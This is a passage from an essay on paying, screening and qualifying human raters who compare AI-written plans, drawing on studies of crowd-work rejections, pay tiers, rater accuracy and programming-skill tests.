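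Some researchers rejected everything a worker had submitted. Turkopticon's *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, a petition that reached 1,000 signatures, asked Amazon to limit how many of these rejections could count against a worker's approval rate, and suggested ten a day. This limit would have protected workers' access to other tasks without forcing researchers to pay for bad work. Turkopticon's *Mass rejections are still very real* reports that after one mass rejection, some workers had their rejections reversed and others did not, with no clear explanation for either outcome.

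Prolific makes it harder to reject work. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* says that researchers must reject submissions one at a time, and that every study has a default limit on rejections. To exceed it, a researcher must send the company the questions and the answers they object to. Researchers can also reverse a rejection if their account has enough money to pay for the submission.

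Workers can also dispute a decision. In *Why was my submission rejected?*, Prolific tells them to message the researcher and, for a rejection over speed, to contact support if they hear nothing for seven days. Support can review the case and offers mediation. If it finds the rejection unfair, it clears the worker's record, but the worker "may" receive the payment, depending on the circumstances. Because a worker could win the appeal and still not be paid, the lab should promise to pay anyone who wins.

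Prolific also asks workers to approach the researcher or its support team before a university's ethics board. That is sensible for a missing payment, but a research subject should be free to contact the board first. The lab can put all of this in a short notice:

> Your choices between plans will never affect your pay. For each pair you judge, we ask for one reason that mentions a particular step. One sentence is enough. We will reject your work only if you fail two or more of the four attention checks, or if your reasons are blank, gibberish or unrelated to the plans. Before rejecting anything, we will tell you which rule we think applies and wait seven days for your reply. Someone who did not make the first decision will read it. If we were wrong, we will pay you in full. You can also contact Prolific or [ethics board] at any time.

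Seven days fits within Prolific's 21-day limit if the lab checks its data promptly.

### Different pay for similar judgements

Researchers pay very different rates for judging AI-related text. For *SafeTutors*, a test of whether AI tutors undermine learning, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) used three groups of raters to check the questions. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare and score AI-written legal work.

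| Study | Raters | Hourly pay | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues | 6 undergraduates | $5 | Check that questions are scientifically sound and realistic |
| Hazra and colleagues | 24 crowd workers | $10 | Check that questions fit a category of risk, using simplified guidelines |
| Hazra and colleagues | 3 doctoral students | $15 | Check that questions fit a category of risk, using full guidelines |
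| ExpertQA | 484 specialists | $15 | Check AI answers in their own field |
| Yang and colleagues | 40 lawyers from a vendor | Typically $100–150 | Compare and score legal work |
| Yang and colleagues | 11 lawyers from two law firms | Nothing extra | Compare and score legal work |

In *SafeTutors*, the crowd workers and doctoral students did the most similar work. The doctoral students used more detailed guidelines and had to suggest a better category when one did not fit, which may justify the extra $5. The undergraduates' task was different, but it required at least two years of university science. Their $5 was above the local minimum wage but below the $8 that Prolific would have required for anyone on its platform. Based on the reported times, paying all six undergraduates the crowd workers' rate would have cost about $490 more.

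All three groups also had to complete a calibration exercise before the main task. The paper mentions paying for that time only in the case of the doctoral students, who already had the highest rate.

The pay gap in *JudgmentBench* is harder to explain by differences in the work, because all the lawyers received the same set of tasks. The law-firm lawyers took part through their firms' pro bono programmes, while the vendor, Snorkel AI, paid its lawyers according to seniority and practice area. The researchers valued law-firm time at $1,000 an hour and vendor time at $125 to estimate what the data was worth. Their total of $48,500 for about 242 hours implies that the law-firm lawyers contributed roughly 21 hours, which made up 9 percent of the time and 43 percent of the estimated value.

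An associate may find it hard to refuse a project the firm supports, although volunteering is not exploitation and these volunteers are probably well paid. Pro bono work usually serves people who cannot afford a lawyer, but one beneficiary here was Harvey, a legal AI company that supplied the tasks, and one of its employees co-wrote the paper. The public also benefits because the researchers released the data.

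Commercial raters are also divided into tiers. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (The Guardian, 2025) reported that the contractor GlobalLogic paid starting rates of $16 an hour to general raters and $21 to "super raters", who have specialist knowledge. *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (WIRED, 2025) reported that pay within the higher tier also differed by hiring route. Super raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

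### Whether programmers should earn more

Equal pay for equal work means that people who do the same job under the same conditions should receive the same pay. Suppose the lab recruits 25 programmers and 25 people who cannot code, all to compare the same plans, and considers paying the programmers $40 an hour instead of $17.

The most practical argument for the premium is that programmers are scarce. They may ignore a $17 listing, and Prolific advises paying more for unusual participants and experienced AI raters. This is a good reason to raise the rate until enough programmers sign up, but it doesn't explain why the other raters should stay at $17. The lab could reasonably reply that those raters already get a fair wage and that research money is limited. Unequal pay above a decent minimum is less troubling than pay below it.

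But unequal pay would also damage this study. The lab wants to know whether programmers judge plans differently from other workers. If programmers also earn more than twice as much, the higher pay may lead them to read more carefully, and the lab could mistake the effect of pay for the effect of skill.

The unequal version costs about $3,090, and paying all 50 raters $40 an hour costs about $4,330. For roughly the price of the unequal version, the lab could pay 35 raters equally, with a less precise result. First, though, it should leave the $17 listing open longer and see who applies.

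Training costs are a better argument for higher pay when the task uses the training. A programmer spent years learning to notice that a database change will delete customer records, and a lab that asks programmers to find such faults is paying for that knowledge. If the lab asks only which plan someone would rather use, it isn't paying for that knowledge, even if the person has a computer science degree.

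Forgone income is the weakest of the usual arguments for unequal pay. A programmer who normally earns $60 an hour may give up more than a shop assistant by rating plans during working hours, but many people rate them in the evening, when neither would be working. Compensating for forgone income also tends to give the most money to those who already have the most, as the $1,000 and $125 valuations in *JudgmentBench* suggest. Forgone income could justify replacing wages that a rater actually lost, but not paying everyone in a well-paid profession a higher rate.

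Harder work is the clearest reason to pay a premium, because the extra money is for the task and anyone who can do the task can earn it. The lab could pay all 50 raters $17 an hour for the comparisons, then offer a separate half-hour job, at $60 an hour, finding steps in the plans that cannot work. If 25 people take it, the total is $2,600. The second job has to be real work with its own results; otherwise it just hides unequal pay. It should also be open to self-taught raters who can find the faults but have no computing degree.

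## Deciding whether to require technical skill

A lab that asks raters to find unworkable steps in a plan needs people with enough technical skill to recognise them. The need to recruit only programmers is much less obvious when raters are asked which of two plans is better.

Whether raters need technical skill depends on what "better" means when they judge a plan. Suppose a clinic wants to replace its phone bookings with an app, and an AI system has written a plan for building it. A rater could be judging whether the plan would work. If one step moves the appointments to a new database and loses everything booked more than a month ahead, the plan is faulty whatever anyone thinks of it, and a programmer is far more likely than a layperson to notice.

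A rater could be judging whether a plan would help the person following it, rather than whether it is correct. A correct plan can still be too hard for a clinic's part-time web developer to follow, for example if it assumes tools the developer has never used. Technical skill helps somewhat with this judgment, but an expert may forget what beginners find hard.

The rater could instead be judging whether they want the plan's outcome. If the plan closes the phone line, some patients will lose their only way of booking. A programmer has no special authority on whether that is acceptable. Raters need to know that the line will close. The plan may call this "decommission the legacy telephony gateway", but the lab can explain it in a sentence.

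The argument for admitting only technically skilled raters usually runs like this:

1. Which plan is better often depends on flaws that are hard to see.
2. Raters without technical skill miss these flaws, and raters with it find them.
3. Wrong judgements mislead people who rely on the results, or train models to write bad plans.
4. So the lab should admit only raters with technical skill.

People who argue for requiring technical skill tend to support the claim that unskilled raters miss flaws in plans, but not the claim that skilled raters would catch them. Both matter, because a lab gains nothing by replacing a rater who misses a flaw with a more expensive rater who misses it too.

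### Flaws that reading does not reveal

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can tell by reading which plan will help them. They built Planorama, a website where 126 people answered 300 questions with the help of AI-written plans. Half were school maths problems and half were trivia questions that required several facts.

For each question, one of four language models from 2024 wrote two plans, which gave directions but not the answer. Raters picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. The website then showed them one of the two plans, chosen at random, one step at a time. They had three minutes to finish, with a calculator for maths and a search tool for trivia. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 records of someone following a plan.

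Each rater could follow only one of the two plans for a question, because they would know the answer after the first. A plan could therefore look good only because more skilled raters happened to get it. The team corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It sets the probability of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s − d))), where *s* is the rater's skill, *d* is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and *g* is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation models the time taken to reach correct answers. Since both plans are for the same question, the one with the lower difficulty is more helpful.

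Most raters preferred the more helpful plan for 52 percent of the maths questions and 56 percent of the trivia questions. Choosing at random would give 50 percent on average, and with only 150 questions of each kind, it could easily match the raters' results.

The raters were probably a little better than these figures suggest. Fewer than ten people, on average, followed each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful. If three-quarters of the labels were right, raters who picked the better plan 60 percent of the time would appear to do so only 55 percent of the time. But in a comparison that does not depend on the labels, Balepur and colleagues found that people were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had turned down as with the one they had picked.

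The researchers read all 129 cases in which most raters preferred the less helpful plan. For a question about which country originated the sport that the Auckland Aces play, raters preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it got the answer. In a basketball problem, most raters preferred the familiar method of adding up the whole season before dividing. Only 30 percent of people who used that plan answered correctly, while everyone who used the game-by-game plan did.

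Premise 1 is therefore true, but these examples do not support requiring technical skill. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, and a software engineer could not have known that the search tool would fail. The team also examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. Most failed because a person or an AI agent carried out a correct step badly. One person, told to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica", multiplied by six instead of seven. A specialist checking that plan for errors would have approved the step.

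Balepur and colleagues recruited English speakers from university courses and online forums and did not select them for technical skill. They excluded seven people who failed attention checks. Raters received course credit or $1 a question. With a three-minute limit per question, paid raters earned at least $20 an hour, unless the limit excluded time spent comparing plans. The 12 fastest and most accurate also received $50 each. Students could earn credit by answering 25 questions, which took most of them about half an hour, or by doing another assignment of equal difficulty. An ethics board approved the project.

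The study's main limits are its old models and simple tasks. Newer models would make fewer mistakes on school maths, and a three-minute problem doesn't represent a software project well. But a longer plan has more places where a fault could go unnoticed, and nobody can check most long plans by reading for a few minutes.

### Whether skilled raters find the flaws

Programmers often have to judge an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Two-thirds of the programmers were professional developers. Each received a $12 gift card for a survey that took 45 to 60 minutes.

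The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions, but also 51 percent of the incorrect ones. The difference shows that they were not simply guessing, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, averaging roughly 4 out of 5. One function listed the items that two lists had in common. Its faulty assertion would have raised a false alarm whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10 percent of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the fault.

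Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, expertise in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Explanations in plain English did not help. Explanations that left something out led to worse judgements than exact ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation. Most plans are also written in plain English and leave something out, so these results are worrying for anyone who judges plans.

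Programmers also took longer to find a fault than to miss one, averaging 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. With a fixed payment per judgement, they would have earned about a quarter more per minute for the wrong answers.

The study used assertions written by older models, not plans, and it had no comparison group of non-programmers, who would surely have done worse at reading code. Even so, the result undermines the idea that a lab can trust verdicts simply because they come from programmers. Technical skill may be necessary for finding some faults, but it clearly doesn't guarantee that people will find them.

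### What specialists noticed in research plans

A skill requirement seems reasonable for tasks like the one in Meta's study of AI-written research plans. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning specialists, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans that a language model wrote before and after extra training. The plans addressed 100 research goals drawn from published papers. Three specialists judged each pair, with 45 minutes allowed for each judgement, or 225 hours in total.

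The specialists preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of judgements. (The paper's abstract says 70 percent of goals, which is not the same thing.) They also compared the plans on five separate criteria:

| Criterion | Judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound and thorough | 72.5% |
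| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The low mark for feasibility is the study's best evidence that human specialists were useful. The trained model had learned from grades given by a copy of the original model. That grader kept giving higher marks for efficiency as the plans became more complicated, whereas the specialists noticed the complexity. But the study didn't include people without a machine learning background for comparison, and they might also have noticed that one plan had more unnecessary steps. They would probably have found it harder to judge soundness, which includes whether an experiment rules out competing explanations.

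The specialists may have agreed with each other less than the headline result suggests. They were unanimous on only 33 goals, 31 in favour of the trained model and two against. If each specialist had ignored the plans and favoured the trained model at random 70 percent of the time, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals, 34 in favour and three against. Tied scores may hide some agreement, but the study is still much better evidence about which model is better overall than about which plan is better for a given goal.

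Nobody carried out the plans. For the overall score, the specialists rated how useful a plan would be to "an average ML graduate student", so they were predicting what would help someone else. Some of them were graduate students and may have predicted this well, but Planorama's raters could not even predict what would help themselves. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they used preferences in place of results, and consider preferences a useful proxy when the AI assists a human scientist.

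### When wrong judgements do damage

Premise 3 is the easiest to accept. If raters wrongly prefer one model's plans and the lab reports that model as better, people will choose the wrong model. If the lab trains a reward model on the same choices, later plans will repeat whatever the raters mistakenly liked.

There is some evidence of the second problem. Balepur and colleagues had six reward models score the Planorama plans. The models' choices matched raters' preferences 53 to 67 percent of the time, but matched what helped people only 51 to 60 percent of the time. Superficial features, such as the number of steps and how many words a plan shared with the question, explained 12 to 14 percent of the variation in raters' preferences, 37 to 58 percent of the variation in AI models' preferences, and almost none of the variation in helpfulness. One would expect this if training exaggerates people's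 shortcuts, although the study did not trace the models' reliance on these features back to the people whose choices trained them.

A lab can make up for raters' mistakes by hiring more raters, provided the mistakes are independent. If each rater picks the better plan 60 percent of the time, the majority of three raters is right 65 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 raters about 98 percent of the time. But if most raters prefer short, tidy plans even when they are worse, hiring more of them won't correct the error and will make the wrong answer look more certain.

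Requiring technical skill helps most when it removes a mistake that most people make. But it can also introduce a mistake that is common among skilled people. Nine out of ten programmers accepted the faulty assertion about the two lists, so taking a majority vote among them would almost certainly not have caught the error.

### What a requirement costs

The most serious objection to a skill requirement is that it keeps people affected by a plan from judging it. If only programmers judge the clinic's app, the study will measure only programmers' opinions of a booking system that other people need.

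*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) shows how far specialists judging emotional support can differ from the people they are judging for. The study used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another responded. Three communication specialists, all co-authors, rated the responses on 21 questions, such as how much the supporter validated the other person's emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of crowd workers.

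Median agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 between pairs of specialists and 0.33 between crowd workers and specialists. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 instead of 0.33, but its detailed results support 0.33.) Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than specialists did on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the specialists considered it dismissive, while one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's emotions.

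Ratings from the people who received the support weaken this argument for specialists. For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues had recipients' ratings on six of the questions, including how understood and cared for they felt. Crowd workers' agreement with the recipients was 0.33, and specialists' was 0.11. The researchers warn that recipients and crowd workers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they are. That could well explain part of the gap. Even so, it is hard to see why a specialist's rating of whether someone felt understood should overrule that person's own.

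The specialists may still be right about what good support looks like, just as a programmer may be right that a popular plan will fail. But specialists and recipients are answering different questions, and a lab that collects answers from only one group should not present them as answers to both questions.

Requiring technical skill also excludes people who could do the paid work. Nobody has a right to a particular two-hour task, and researchers often exclude people for good reasons. But the lab pays $37 a session, much more than many tasks do, and if it filters by degree, a self-taught programmer would never learn that the work existed. The lab owes the people it excludes at least a sound reason, and a guess that programmers are more careful is not enough.

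The third drawback is that credentials are used as a proxy for competence. A filter for computer science graduates admits someone who last wrote code ten years ago and excludes a parent who runs the booking system at their teenager's school. Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that even recent, relevant experience may do little to predict who will catch a fault. Qualified workers can also hand the work to a chatbot, the problem that led Meta to hide instructions in its guidelines.

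### Getting accuracy without excluding people

One could answer these objections by training ordinary raters instead of excluding them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training did not close the gap between crowd workers and specialists. They base this on conversations whose raters had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. These raters' agreement with the specialists was 0.51 on whether a response explored the other person's feelings, compared with at least 0.74 among the specialists.

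The other results from the same conversations are more encouraging. On whether the response expressed warmth or concern, the trained raters' agreement with the specialists' median rating was 0.70, higher than the agreement between any two specialists. Their median agreement across the three questions was 0.51, higher than for any other set of conversations. The questions and rating scales differed between sets, so this does not prove that the training worked. But these results are a poor reason to give up on training, and an hour of paid practice costs much less than a specialist.

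Training raters suits questions about whether a plan would work, but it is riskier for questions about what people want, because the lab may teach raters to report the lab's preferences instead of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed how easily this happens by training people to judge a driving game by its points.

Another option is to let raters carry out the plan, as Balepur and colleagues recommend. This excludes no one, and it is a far better test of whether a plan helps than reading it. Their study cost about $4,000. The method is impractical when a plan takes six weeks, and unacceptable when it could hurt someone. A lab with software plans might have people attempt only the first hour of work, or only the step that raters disagree about.

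An AI agent could carry out the plan instead, but its success may not predict a person's. In Planorama, the plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent also worked better for people on 57 percent of maths questions and 63 percent of trivia questions. A more capable agent would not necessarily predict people's success better, because an agent that makes no mistakes cannot show where people would go wrong.

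The most promising approach is to use specialists only to check correctness. Programmers look for steps that would fail, and the lab explains their findings in plain language to a wider group, which then chooses between the plans. A patient who reads "This plan would lose bookings made more than a month ahead" does not need to understand databases to weigh that fault. The programmers should report faults without recommending a plan, or their own preferences will influence the wider group's choice.

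At the invented lab, a programmer would take about 33 hours to check all 200 plans at ten minutes each, which would cost $2,000 at the $60 an hour the lab was considering for fault-finding. If programmers miss half of the faults, as they did with assertions, adding a second independent check would reduce the share missed to a quarter and double the cost. It would also produce more false alarms. The programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested wrongly rejected 26 percent of correct assertions, and at that rate at least one of two checkers would object to 45 percent of sound plans.

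The lab can reduce false alarms by asking checkers to demonstrate the failure, for instance by describing a booking that would disappear. When Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud, those who judged an assertion to be false had usually worked through a counterexample. Those who relied on intuition were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

Even after separating correctness from preference, a lab must decide what to do when people want a plan that helps them less. Balepur and colleagues worry that a model trained only on what helps people would become paternalistic. Someone may reasonably choose a slower plan because they will learn more from it or find it less stressful. The lab should correct any mistaken beliefs they have about the plan and then accept their choice.

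### Choosing the least restrictive requirement

A reasonable rule is to admit anyone who can answer the question, and to screen people only for an ability that the lab cannot supply. The lab can apply it in four steps:

1. Write the question as raters will see it. If "Which plan is better?" mixes correctness, helpfulness and preference, ask about them separately.
2. Name a specific mistake that a rater without the skill would make. If nobody on the team can think of one, drop the requirement.
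3. Try to prevent that mistake by explaining terms, giving raters paid practice or letting them try the plan.
4. If that fails, test for the ability itself and let anyone take the test. Require a job or a degree only when the study is about people who hold one.

Even a mild requirement can fail to match the knowledge a task needs. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to rate the reasoning and actions of simulated pedestrians, including whether the pedestrians were right to break traffic rules during a fire. Raters had to speak fluent English and have taken at least one course in social science, computer science or a related field. The researchers explained that raters had to understand terms such as "legitimacy" and "situational cue". But a computer science course may never mention legitimacy, and a short definition with a practice question would probably have been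 enough for people who had taken no such course.

Applied to plans, the rule gives different answers for different questions:

| What the lab asks | Whom it should admit |
|---|---|
| Does this plan contain a step that cannot work? | Anyone who passes a test of finding such steps |
| Would this plan help a beginner? | Beginners, who should try at least part of it |
| Would you want this result? | People whom the result would affect |
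| Would professional programmers adopt this plan? | Professional programmers |
| Do programmers choose differently from other people? | Both groups, on the same terms |

The invented lab is asking the last of these questions, so it should not require technical skill for its 50 places. It should record who can program and recruit enough programmers and non-programmers to compare them. The separate fault-finding job does need a skill requirement, which the lab should check by testing whether people can find a planted fault rather than by asking where they studied.

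## Testing for technical skill

The hypothetical lab needs to know which of its 50 raters can program, so it can compare them with the rest. For its separate fault-finding job, it also needs people who can find unworkable steps in plans. Any method of checking skill will admit some people who lack it and reject some who have it, and many of those rejected will have spent time applying.

### Filters and self-reported skill

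A platform filter shows only that a worker once ticked a box to report a skill. It takes none of the applicant's time, but it hides the task from anyone who left the box blank. Some researchers rely on filters alone. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), an experiment on whether programmers adopt AI-written code, selected Prolific workers who reported JavaScript experience, had English as their main language and had an approval rate of at least 95 percent. That rate shows that a worker satisfied earlier researchers, whose studies may not have involved programming.

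Russo (2022), in *Recruiting Software Engineers on Prolific*, credits platforms with letting researchers select people who meet a study's exact requirements. Ebert, Serebrenik and colleagues (2022) struggled to do this in *On Recruiting Experienced GitHub Contributors for Interviews and Surveys on Prolific*. They wanted to interview people who had both contributed to open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and reviewed other people's changes to it. They applied Prolific's software development filter and asked 300 workers whether they had done both. Of the 74 who said yes, the team invited 54 and interviewed eight, but only two had the right experience. The other six had a different idea of what "open source" means.

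In a second round, with 22 workers who matched the same filter, six said they did not program and only five worked in software development. The others included an artisan, a store manager and a photographer.

Filters for other kinds of expertise can fail too. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people read Reddit comments and decide whether "they" meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Prolific workers who had listed "English language" as a skill were right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for workers recruited without that filter. Local linguistics students scored 80.8 percent, although English was not their first language.

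Hartmann suspects that workers did not realise "English language" was supposed to mean linguistics. That seems likely, since most fluent speakers could tick the box honestly. The study included only seven local students, and their lead over the crowd workers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), so it is weak evidence that linguists do better.

### Credentials

Credentials are harder to fake than self-reported skills. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 people and paid them $25 a review to assess research proposals, each with a step-by-step experiment plan. They required applicants to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue and checked this on Google Scholar.

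Applicants can show a publication record in very little time. Requiring one is reasonable for judging research plans, because nobody has a five-minute test for that skill. But co-authors may have done the relevant part of a paper, and the requirement excludes an engineer who runs such experiments every week and never publishes them.

### Questions that programmers find easy

A test can be short if it only has to separate people who program from people who don't. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Do you really code?*, wrote 16 multiple-choice questions that programmers should answer quickly and other people should find hard to guess or look up. They tried them on three groups:

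- 50 known programmers, of whom 17 were computer science students and 33 were professional developers
- 100 presumed non-programmers, half of them students (mostly of economics) and half workers on the platform Clickworker who did not list programming as a skill
- 52 Clickworker workers who did list it

The researchers then tested eight of the questions on 47 more workers who did not list programming. They asked these workers to pretend to be programmers, let them search the internet, and paid them €2 plus €2 for each correct answer. The table shows the percentage of each group that answered correctly.

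| Question | Known programmers | Presumed non-programmers | Workers listing programming | Non-programmers paid to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which website do you use most for programming help? | 100 | 6 | 58 | 62 |
| What is this function's parameter? | 100 | 13 | 63 | 28 |
| Which value suits a Boolean (a true-or-false variable)? | 100 | 25 | 79 | 77 |
| What is a recursive function? | 100 | 30 | 79 | 77 |
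| What does a compiler do? | 100 | 33 | 79 | 77 |
| What does this code return? ("hello world" backwards) | 94 | 7 | 46 | 26 |
| Which of these lesser-known languages have you used? (nearly all invented) | 98 | 91 | 96 | 85 |

Of the workers who listed programming, 42 percent scored lower on the full set of 16 questions than the weakest known programmer. That cut-off depends on one person's score, so the exact figure could easily have been different. But the known programmers got nearly every question right, while many of these workers got fewer than half right.

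Questions that involved reading code screened out impostors much better than questions about definitions, which were nearly useless against people with a search engine and a reason to cheat. A time limit makes definition questions more effective. Allowing 30 seconds for the recursion question would have reduced the number of impostors who passed it from 36 to 8, but 4 of the 50 real programmers would have failed. The limit would also disadvantage people who read slowly or use a screen reader.

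A single screening question, even a good one, lets in too many people who can't program. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants can program and the other 70 try to cheat. If the only question were the one about the function's parameter, all 30 programmers and about 19 cheaters would pass, so two in five of the people admitted could not program. Adding the "hello world" question would reduce the number of cheaters to about five if success on the two questions were unrelated. In practice, more would probably pass, because someone good at finding one answer is probably good at finding the other.

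Researchers still use these questions. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of people who work on open-source software, required applicants to answer every screening question correctly. It sensibly used both code-reading questions, but it also used the list of invented languages. Danilova and colleagues advise against that list because most non-programmers truthfully choose "None of the above" and pass.

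### Who passes in practice

Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, needed people who could program in Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Their screening survey paid £0.35 and drew 680 responses, and they counted 428 as eligible. Of these, 206 said they knew Node.js, but only 55 passed the screening. About 85 percent of those who passed were men, which could affect the results of a preference study.

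Another 664 people, or 12 for every person admitted, returned the survey or ran out of time and received no pay. Some probably saw that they did not qualify and left within seconds, but others may have worked through several questions first.

Node.js is a narrow skill, so a test of general programming should admit more people. Tahaei and Vaniea (2022), in *Recruiting Participants With Programming Skills*, gave five of Danilova's questions to 613 people who said they could program. They came from four platforms and a mailing list for computer science students. Of the crowd workers, 27 percent answered all five correctly, compared with 40 percent of those who called themselves developers and 89 percent of the students. The students also cost least to recruit, and Prolific did best of the four platforms.

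Most of the 11 percent of students who failed could presumably program a little, since everyone on the mailing list had completed at least a year of computer science. Four of the five questions had time limits, and one mistake was enough to fail. A lab that uses the same pass mark can expect to turn away perhaps one in ten people who can program.

*Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) compared 706 people from six sources: Mechanical Turk, Prolific, the freelance sites Upwork and Freelancer, developers with apps on Google Play, and computer science students. The team had to replace its first Mechanical Turk sample after finding many invalid and near-identical answers, probably from people using several accounts. The replacement workers, who had to answer two of Danilova's questions, still rated their skills in most programming languages higher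 than the other groups rated theirs. They may have been more skilled or may have overstated their skills, and self-ratings cannot show which.

The alternatives to crowd work have drawbacks too. Kaur's team sent unsolicited emails to 76,978 Google Play developers and got 103 valid responses, or about one for every 750 emails. Researchers can check freelancers' experience on their profiles but have to hire them one at a time, and some freelancers tried to bargain over the pay. The team recommends Upwork for small studies with demanding tasks, so it would suit the lab's fault-finding job better than its 50-person comparison.

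### What chatbots changed

In Danilova's adversarial test, participants who cheated had to search for each answer and work out which result applied. A chatbot can now do both in seconds, and it can read code as well as answer questions such as what recursion means. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024) cites research finding that AI tools have made programming screening tests ineffective.

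Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024), in *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, replaced multiple-choice questions with written ones. In two studies, they asked applicants to comment on a definition of software quality. They read every answer, taking at most 50 applicants a day, and admitted 436 of 914 people in the first study and 480 of 1,000 in the second. In a third study, applicants had to write a short function, explain three kinds of software testing and describe a project they had helped to succeed. The researchers read the answers and then used ChatGPT to check whether an AI had written them.

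In the third study, 197 of 200 applicants qualified, but 30 percent of those who started did not finish. Alami and colleagues think that unqualified people left because the survey included a warning about checks for AI-written text. They may be right, but a competent programmer might also decline to write code and two short essays for £0.75, especially if an AI detector's mistake could lower their approval rate.

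The detector is the least trustworthy part of this method. Alami and colleagues cite tests in which such tools were 55 to 97 percent accurate. Suppose 20 of 200 applicants use a chatbot, and the detector is 90 percent accurate for both chatbot users and honest applicants. It would catch 18 of the chatbot users and accuse 18 honest applicants. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) followed the same approach with up to 500 applicants, using GPT-4o to check the answers. At that scale, even a small rate of false accusations would affect several people.

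In *Reading Between the Code Lines*, Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues (2026) tried to make chatbots less convenient for applicants by showing code as images, because chatbots such as ChatGPT limited how many images people could submit free each day. Applicants also had to say that they had built security features and used code-scanning tools. Of 200 applicants after the pilot, 81 were suitable. Images prevent copying and pasting, but anyone with a paid account or free queries left can upload a screenshot, so the method mostly deters casual cheating.

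*Context-aware Code Summary Generation* used no entrance test and instead put three questions with clear answers among the real ones. The researchers told participants that these questions existed but not which ones they were, and removed the results of four of the 64 people. This method saves applicants from taking a separate test and catches people who stop paying attention after getting in, but it doesn't catch someone who gives every question to a good chatbot.

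A very high pass mark can make matters worse. In Hartmann's pronoun study, the best AI model scored 94.5 percent, and only one of the 73 people beat it. A pass mark of 90 percent would have excluded the other 72 people and admitted anyone who copied the model's answers.

### Trying a sample of the work

A sample task measures the skill the lab needs more directly than general programming questions do. The difference matters for finding faults, because the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested could read Python but still accepted about half of the incorrect assertions.

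The drawback of testing for technical skill is the time it takes. Danilova and colleagues describe a test by Bergersen and colleagues in which 65 professional developers spent two days on 19 Java tasks. They also describe a study in which Acar and colleagues began with a short programming task, but switched to five multiple-choice questions after people complained that the task took too long. In the Bergersen test, skill increased with experience mainly in the first year, and the relationship disappeared after about four years, so a lab that requires ten years' experience is probably excluding people for no benefit.

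*Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) tested Mechanical Turk workers before they looked for faults in real programs. The test had five questions about how changing a line of code could affect a program's output. Workers needed three correct answers to pass and received a dollar for taking the test. There were four versions, to stop answers from spreading, and workers could try each version once. One attempt per person would have been better, because extra attempts make it easier to pass by guessing. If every question had five options, someone guessing at random would have about a 6 percent chance of passing one version, but a 21 percent chance of passing at least one of the four.

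For its fault-finding job, the lab could show applicants short software plans and ask them to identify any step that cannot work and say what would go wrong. The test needs more than one planted fault. If a competent programmer finds each fault half the time, the lab would reject half of competent programmers with a one-fault test, but only one in eight if it planted three faults and required applicants to find at least one. The test also needs some sound plans, because otherwise people who object to every step would pass.

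A current chatbot could probably pass this test too. The lab can ask a few successful applicants to explain an answer on a short paid call, and plant more faults in the real work. Neither check would catch everyone who uses AI, so the lab should acknowledge in its paper that some of its fault-finders may have done so.

### Why people claim skills they lack

Some false claims are fraud. Kaur and colleagues suspected that the same person had filled in their survey from several accounts, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for doing that. They also removed 68 people who said in the screening survey that they had worked as developers but contradicted this in the main survey, although some of them may have read the two questions differently.

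Many false claims of technical skill look more like misunderstanding than deception. Danilova and colleagues point out that people who use Excel or write code for web pages may sincerely believe that they program. Seven of the 52 workers who listed programming on their profiles later chose "I don't program" in the survey, which someone trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. The six people whose interviews Ebert and colleagues discarded had agreed to discuss their open-source work with specialists, and they probably would have refused if they knew they had none.

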